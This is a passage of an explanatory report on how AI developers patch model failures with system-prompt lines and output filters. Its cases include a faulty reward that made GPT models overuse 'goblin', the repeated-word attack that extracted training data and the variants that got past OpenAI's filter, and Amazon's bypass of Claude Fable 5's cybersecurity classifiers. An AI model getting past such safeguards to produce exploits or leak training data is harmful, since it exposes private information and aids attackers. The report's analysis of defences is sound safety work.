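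Users had tested Grok 4 before the change, but neither The Decoder nor Willison reports repeating the questions afterwards. Asking the question about Israel 50 times with each of the old and new system prompts would have been an easy way to find out whether the patch worked.

### Goblins in GPT-5.5

OpenAI measured its models' overuse of the word "goblin" more precisely, because counting a word is easier than judging flattery. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses therefore used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

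During training, a reward for sounding nerdy scored answers with these words higher than answers without them in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI checked. The habit then spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused some of the model's own answers as training examples, which made the words even more common.

In March 2026, the company retired the Nerdy personality, and GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often. The company also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. These measures came too late for GPT-5.5, which mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never offered that personality.

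Employees noticed the habit when they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so the company added an instruction to the Codex system prompt. It told the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres or pigeons unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the ban appeared twice in the prompt, perhaps because one mention had not been enough. OpenAI hasn't published a comparison of Codex with and without the instruction. The lasting fix depends on training later models on the cleaned data from the start.

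### Facts missing from Claude's training

Anthropic uses Claude's system prompt to supply facts that the model couldn't have learned or had learned badly. In May 2025, the prompt for Claude 4 stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 US election and was president. Willison (2025), in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, suggests that it had to be so explicit because models had learned for years to reject Trump's false claim to have won in 2020, and could easily apply the same correction to a true statement about 2024.

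A newer example concerns the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Claude Opus 5, released in July, has reliable knowledge only up to the end of May. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), a collection of the model's system prompts, includes a notice with the dates of the suspension and the reason for it. The notice also instructs Claude to confirm the events if asked and to look for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026) interprets the notice as a way to prevent wrong answers.

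A missing fact is probably the easiest failure to patch. A few sentences are enough, and the model usually has no strong habit that conflicts with them. But the developer has to keep the text up to date. Anthropic began redirecting some Fable requests to other models in June, and in November the Opus 5 prompt still described this arrangement as "very recent".

### Self-harm and child safety in Claude Fable 5

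Anthropic has also used the system prompt for more serious problems. In tests before the launch of Fable 5, it found that the model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had, and that there was room for improvement in child safety. Anthropic largely dealt with both by updating the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat service, and said it was working on the same problems in training for future releases (Anthropic, 2026).

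Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), a page with Russian headings, reproduces the launch-day prompt in the original English. The prompt contains detailed rules for situations that a general instruction to be careful might not cover. For example, if someone describes a bad experience with crisis services, Claude should acknowledge it without agreeing that all future help will fail.

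The next model, Fable 5.1, still needed such rules. Its system prompt added an instruction never to tell people that self-harm works or helps them, even if they say it does. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) describes the line as an extra nudge on a serious issue. He thinks it is hard to prevent such replies through training alone because developers also teach models to affirm what users say.

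Anthropic's tests with and without the chat service's safety instructions are better evidence than any of these episodes. On clearly harmful requests, the instructions cut unsafe responses about sixfold for Fable 5 and more than tenfold for Fable 5.1. Opus 5 also improved, both on single requests and in longer conversations. The tests measured the effect of the instructions as a whole, not of any one line.

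### What happens when a new model ships

If a line in the prompt is a stopgap, the developer should be able to delete it once training has solved the problem. Anthropic publishes past versions of its prompts, so outsiders can check:

| Instruction | In the prompt for | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Count letters one at a time | Claude 3.7 | Gone in Claude 4 (May 2025) |
| Quote a puzzle's conditions before solving it | Claude 3.7 | Gone in Claude 4 |
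| Trump is the current president | Claude 4, Opus 4.6 | Gone in Opus 4.7 (April 2026) |
| Avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" | Opus 4.6 | Gone in Opus 4.7, back in Opus 5 (July 2026) |
| Fable 5's suspension and return | Opus 5 | Still there on 9 November 2026 |

The line about Trump disappeared for a clear reason. Opus 4.7 has reliable knowledge up to January 2026, a year after the inauguration.

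A developer may delete a line from the system prompt even though the new model still has the problem the line addressed. Willison tried two of the old problems on Claude Sonnet 4. It counted the Rs in "strawberry" correctly with and without a system prompt. But it failed a riddle altered to catch models that recite the familiar answer, and it still failed when he put the old instruction back. Anthropic may have dropped that line because it no longer helped. Willison tried only one question of each kind, so the evidence is slight.

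The ban on "genuinely" and "honestly" shows that a habit can come back. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, presumed that Anthropic had removed the ban because the new model no longer overused the words. Fable 5's prompt didn't have the ban either. But Anthropic restored it for Opus 5, three months after removing it, and added an explanation that such words sound disingenuous. The ban was also in Fable 5.1's prompt in September. Breunig guesses that the habit was hard to train out, or that someone reported it too late.

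Anthropic also adds instructions to its system prompts between model releases. By 30 October, Opus 5's prompt had new rules for questions about children's medicines. Under these rules, Claude should take the dose from the product's official label and should not give a number from memory if it can't find the label. Anthropic doesn't say whether an actual error led to the rules. It also updates the prompts of older models. Its *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) includes a version dated 9 November, almost seven months after that model's release.

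### Who gets the patch

A patch covers every conversation that uses the changed prompt, but a popular model usually runs in many other products. Anthropic's *System prompts* says that updates to Claude's prompt do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build on the model. A company that builds a companionship app on Fable 5 therefore gets the model's weaknesses in self-harm conversations without Anthropic's instructions against them, and would have to write its own. A retrained model would include the correction both in Anthropic's own apps and through the API.

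Developers can copy a line from one model's prompt to another's, but they can also miss a prompt when making a correction. Willison (2025) records that in November 2025 Anthropic copied a line about responding to rude users from Opus 4.5's prompt into the prompts of two smaller models. After Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI removed Grok 3's permission to make politically incorrect statements, but Grok 4's prompt still allowed them if they were well supported.

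Users who run the software on their own computers may be able to delete a corrective instruction from the system prompt. For example, OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the instruction not to mention goblins. Removing that instruction is harmless, but a developer could not rely on a similar one to restrain a hostile user.

### Leaks and unpublished instructions

System prompts tend to become public. Outsiders extracted GPT-4o's prompt and the unpublished parts of Claude 4's, and OpenAI released the Codex prompt with the tool's source code. If a patch corrects a bad habit, publicity may embarrass the developer somewhat, but it also lets outsiders check the repair. A patch against a jailbreak is more sensitive, because attackers may learn from its wording which technique the developer has noticed.

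Even companies that publish their prompts leave parts out. Anthropic publishes one version of each current model's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that Fable 5.1 could describe rules for ending abusive conversations that don't appear in the published text. A line missing from the public version may still be in use elsewhere.

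### Side effects on other answers

A new instruction can change answers that had nothing wrong with them. Fable 5's prompt strongly discouraged bullet points, and Breunig thinks this partly explains why Fable 5 and Opus 5 write so badly, packing curt, list-like points into dense paragraphs. The rule can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5's published prompt never had the strict version. Fable 5.1's prompt relaxed the rule. In October, Anthropic tried instructing Opus 5 to write short, direct sentences instead of "compressed or clever phrasing".

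A model can also copy examples from its system prompt into its answers. Within days of news that two music publishers were suing it, Anthropic added a section to Fable 5.1's prompt against reproducing song lyrics and drawing copyrighted characters. One example shows Claude declining to draw Sonic the Hedgehog on a birthday banner and offering a skateboarding axolotl instead. Anthropic presumably included the example only to explain the rule, but when Willison sent the same request, Claude followed the rule and repeated the axolotl offer almost word for word.

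Anthropic has cut the system prompt of its coding tool, Claude Code, by 80%. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic says in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt* that the newest models do better with shorter prompts, and that examples tend to limit their imagination. If so, each patch may reduce quality more than it would have on an older model, and developers have more reason to delete patches they no longer need.

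### Why the cases give no rate of protection

Nobody can calculate from these episodes what share of failures a prompt patch prevents. Apart from Anthropic's tests, the developers published no counts of failures with and without the patch, and they often changed several things at once. For example, OpenAI began a rollback within a day of introducing its new prompt, and xAI restructured Grok's software while deleting the old instructions.

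Reports can also fall after a patch because users change their behaviour. In an invented example, users report 1,000 bad answers in the week before a patch and 200 in the week after, an apparent reduction of 80%. But the failure was in the news during the first week, and many people were trying to reproduce it. If interest then fell by three quarters, users would have reported about 250 bad answers without the patch, so the patch prevented only about 50, or 20%.

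The known cases are also a biased sample. Outsiders hear about a patch when the failure was conspicuous, the prompt leaked or the developer explained it. Many patches may have worked without publicity, and others may have failed unnoticed. Almost none of the known cases involved an attacker trying to defeat the instruction, whereas in controlled tests, adaptive attackers defeated most instructions of this kind.

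A developer can measure how much a system-prompt patch reduces a failure by saving conversations in which it occurred, along with similar harmless ones, and running them all through the same model with the old and new prompts. Each conversation needs several runs because the model's answers vary. If the failure occurred in 60 of 200 runs with the old prompt and 6 of 200 with the new one, the patch would have cut it by 90% on those conversations. The harmless conversations would show whether the patch made the model's other answers worse.

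## Case reports: failures blocked by a filter

A developer who can't rely on a new system prompt instruction can block the failure with a filter, as OpenAI did twice with ChatGPT and Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5.

### The repeated word

In 2023, researchers found that ChatGPT could drift into unrelated text when told to repeat a word endlessly. Most of this text was nonsense, but *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) reports that a small part came word for word from the model's training data. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis with a chapter on the attack, puts the rate of such copying at 150 times the normal rate. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reports that some of the text contained personal information about ordinary people.

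*OpenAI Says You're Not Allowed To Ask ChatGPT To Repeat Words Endlessly*, an item on a small technology site, reports that the researchers told OpenAI on 30 August and waited 90 days before publishing. By about the time the paper appeared, OpenAI was filtering requests to repeat words endlessly. The filter seems to have been inconsistent at first. 404 Media found that ChatGPT flagged the request as a violation of its rules, but the smaller site's writer tried it and got no warning.

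Dropbox, a file-storage company that uses OpenAI's models in its products, then checked the filter. Breitenbach and Wood (2024), in *Bye Bye Bye*, describe what its security team found:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late November 2023 | The researchers publish, and OpenAI filters the repetition they described |
| 4 January 2024 | Dropbox confirms that the filter blocks it |
| 8–9 January | Close variants get past the filter and draw training text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |
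| 24 January | Dropbox reports the variants to OpenAI |
| 29 January | Dropbox finds that OpenAI now blocks them |

OpenAI had designed the filter to catch the form of repetition that the paper emphasised, and a slightly different form got through. Dropbox found the first variant by chance. It obtained more than 100 tokens of a software manual from GPT-3.5 and a passage of the Book of Genesis from GPT-4. Neither text was sensitive, but the original technique had also produced private details.

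OpenAI closed the gap within five days of hearing about it, but the gap had been open for about two months, so nearly all of the exposure came before the report. Dropbox took 16 days to report its first success. Anyone who found a variant in December and did not report it could have used it for weeks.

### Names that ChatGPT couldn't write

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever the name "David Mayer" came up. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* reports the same error for two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. The Independent's *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* lists other names, including Brian Hood.

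The errors suggest an exact-match output filter, which compares the answer with a list of forbidden strings and cuts it off at the first match. Some users suspected that David de Rothschild, whose middle name is Mayer, had asked for the block, but he denied doing so. The science site ZME Science reported that ChatGPT would discuss him freely as "David de Rothschild" but crashed when it began to write "David Mayer".

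OpenAI removed the block on that name within days and told reporters that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The newspaper Deccan Herald reports that the other names still stopped the chatbot. OpenAI wouldn't discuss individual cases but said ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy.

Hood's case may explain why such a list existed. ChatGPT had made false statements about him, and Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* describes the block as OpenAI's apparent solution to his complaint. Adding a name to a list takes minutes and avoids the difficult task of training a model never to invent facts about one person.

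But the list also stopped ChatGPT from writing anything true about Hood, or about anyone else with his name. Many people are named David Mayer, including a theatre historian. When one user adopted the name in ChatGPT's settings, the chatbot couldn't acknowledge it, according to Futurism's *Blame John Mayer*. Presumably, a chat would also have ended if ChatGPT tried to quote a listed name from a document.

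The filter was also too narrow. A user partly bypassed it with a small formatting change, and it would have missed a false story that identified its subject by job and town. Exact matching enforced OpenAI's rule almost perfectly, but the rule covered a string of letters rather than the false statements the complaint was about.

### Three days of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 are classifiers trained to classify requests by their meaning, so changes in spelling or formatting are less likely to defeat them. The company released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. The classifiers therefore did much to keep the public from using the model's unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws.

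On Thursday, Amazon told the White House that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also offers its models to customers. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

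Officials spent much of Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that at 1 p.m. Eastern time the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. An export-control order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, and users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

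The US government had never before used export controls to halt a commercial AI model that the public already used widely, according to Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. As a stopgap, the suspension of Fable 5 prevented all jailbreaks while the model was offline, but it also prevented people from using the model for ordinary work.

### The safety margin

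Anthropic called the bypass minor, and its reasons depend on how it sets its classifiers. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, which it published in July. "Dual use" means useful to both attackers and defenders.

| Group | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers did |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | Blocked |
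| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allowed many requests but blocked a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing known flaws, analysing logs | Blocked some, though Anthropic meant to allow them |

As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless and lets through only those that look clearly safe. The margin includes much of the low-risk group and some of the benign group.

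An invented example shows how blocking harmless requests can weaken a jailbreak. A classifier scores a request for ransomware at 0.8 and a question about a well-known flaw at 0.5. An attacker finds a disguise that lowers any request's score by 0.3. If the classifier blocks scores of 0.7 and above, the disguised ransomware request scores 0.5 and gets through. If it blocks scores of 0.4 and above, it blocks that request too. Only the disguised question about the flaw, now at 0.2, gets through, so the attacker gains little from beating the classifier. However, the lower threshold also blocks everyone who asks that question openly, and a disguise that lowered scores by 0.5 would still get the ransomware request through.

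Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only into the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious kind. By the end of June, the company considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 minor.

Anthropic's tests support this view of the flaws in Amazon's report, since Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could all find them. The exploit code is harder to reconcile with it, because Anthropic's own list puts writing exploits in the high-risk group. However, every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. The classifiers had let through something they were meant to stop, but an attacker could have got it from another model.

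That settles how much the Amazon researchers obtained, but not how far someone else could have taken the technique, which is harder to test and was closer to what worried the government.

### What "over 99%" covers

While the models were offline, Anthropic worked with the government and Amazon to review the evidence and trained a new classifier against the reported behaviour. The government let more than 100 US companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

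The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that the model may still give information in a very small share of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

The percentage applies only to that technique, which attackers have good reason to change once it stops working. Anthropic published no figure for changed versions, and its announcement omits how many prompts it tested and how much they differed. In RapidResponseBench, the best filter let variants through 16 times as often as the attacks it had been trained on. The same ratio would turn 1% into 16%, but the classifiers and attacks in the two cases differ too much for this to be a forecast.

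There is some reason to expect better results than OpenAI had with the repeated word, because Anthropic aimed the classifier at a behaviour rather than specific wording, so it should recognise at least some rephrasings. But the behaviour was looking for flaws in code, which programmers do every day, so a classifier that covers more variants of the request also stops more ordinary work. The new classifier did flag more routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how much more.

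According to Anthropic, the government's testers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Amazon had bypassed the old ones, so this judgement is little evidence that the repair worked. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, from the testing organisation FAR.AI, describes an independent test in which several hundred thousand automated prompts against a range of models produced no universal jailbreak of the two strongest, one of which was Fable 5. The test searched for techniques that work broadly, so it could have missed a narrow variant of Amazon's.

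Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. Through it, Anthropic could learn of variants sooner than OpenAI learned of the ones Dropbox found.

### Whether the model should have stayed online

Nolan reports that White House adviser David Sacks publicly explained the administration's position. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw Fable 5 until it was fixed, but Amodei had refused. Sacks said the order was issued reluctantly and that he hoped Fable would return to general release once Anthropic had dealt with the problem.

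Other officials were harsher. One accused the company of "recklessness" in FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), which also reports that the administration believed the workaround opened Mythos's full hacking abilities. Anthropic argued that other models could do the same things, but Fortune (2026) reports that this did not sway officials. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports a further suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The evidence is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised the matter with it.

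If officials were right about what the bypass unlocked, a pause made sense, because attackers with Mythos's abilities could do serious damage in the days a repair usually takes. But the deadline left no time for a repair, since building and testing a classifier would have taken all 90 minutes even by Anthropic's quickest estimate. In that time the company could realistically have withdrawn the model or imposed a much broader block, like the one it had already imposed for biology. Even a block on all recognisable security work might have missed requests that looked like ordinary programming.

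The two sides also disagree about what happened on the calls. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the first call included no details of the problem, only the demand to take the model down, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also argues that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to force a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models almost entirely. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and expects that people will eventually find universal ones. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

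AISI's success in breaking every system it had tested supports Anthropic on the first point. Sacks's stated demand was more modest than full robustness, since it concerned one known fault. But a rule that every known jailbreak must be fixed before a model can run would repeatedly take models offline unless it exempted trivial ones, and the disagreement was mainly over whether this jailbreak was trivial.

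Many security specialists objected to the government's response. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report. She thought the researchers had asked questions that any defender would ask. The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that more than 100 security experts and executives signed an open letter against the controls, which they said took good tools away from defenders. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that the order would make AI companies less open with the government.

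Anthropic also had critics outside the government. The Decoder noted that in 2023 Amodei had said a jailbreak could be "life or death", which made it awkward for him to play one down three years later. The company had also released Fable 5 before the government could set up the body that would review such models under a new executive order, though that review was supposedly voluntary. The technology site Techzine considered the bypass trivial and the American response excessive, but it also faulted Anthropic, arguing that the company's alarming talk had backfired and that it now wanted to write rules for its competitors.

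The public evidence favors Anthropic in the dispute over Amazon's findings. But much of that evidence comes from Anthropic or from people it showed the report to, and Amazon has declined to discuss the details.

### Rating a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed scale for the seriousness of a jailbreak. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, published a first version of one. Its Jailbreak Rating Framework covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

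| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About as capable as the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | Lets a novice run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes very expensive computing, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

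Capability gain and scope measure severity, while the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The scores add up to a final rating between low and critical. Capability gain matters most because it sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating. A jailbreak that scores 0 may still need attention, but the developer handles it through its usual policies.

Suppose a tester gets a model to write working exploits for the software behind online shops. The exploits are clearly better than existing tools can produce, but not as good as the unprotected model could write, so the capability gain is 2. The technique works on several shop programs but for no other kind of attack, so the scope is 1. A user needs some skill and has to correct the model a few times, so ease of deployment is also 1. The tester needed weeks and special access to find the technique and told only the developer, so ease of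 discovery is 0. The total is 4 out of 12.

Then someone posts the technique on a public forum, so ease of discovery rises to 3 and the total to 7. A week later, someone builds it into a program that a beginner can run, so ease of deployment rises to 3 and the total to 9. The developer now has far less time, even though the model hasn't changed.

Kumari reports in *Explained* that developers are meant to use the ratings to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic's own draft scale from July, which uses four very similar factors, is also meant to set how fast the company responds. In the example, a developer with a total of 4 could spend several days on a precise classifier. With a total of 9, it might block every request about shop software the same afternoon and narrow the block later.

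A rating can also fall while the model stays the same. Anthropic's draft gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been rated severe. The same jailbreak would score 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw. This is a sensible way to measure what an attacker gains, but it also means that if one company releases a capable model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models get lower ratings, and their developers have less reason to respond quickly.

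The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. The Fable 5 dispute shows where the framework will be hard to apply. The Amazon bypass would score 0 for capability gain on Anthropic's evidence, because other models could do the same work. It would score 3 if it gave access to Mythos's full abilities, as officials believed. Running the same tasks on other models would narrow the disagreement, but testers whom both sides trust would have to finish within hours to inform a decision like the one on 12 June.
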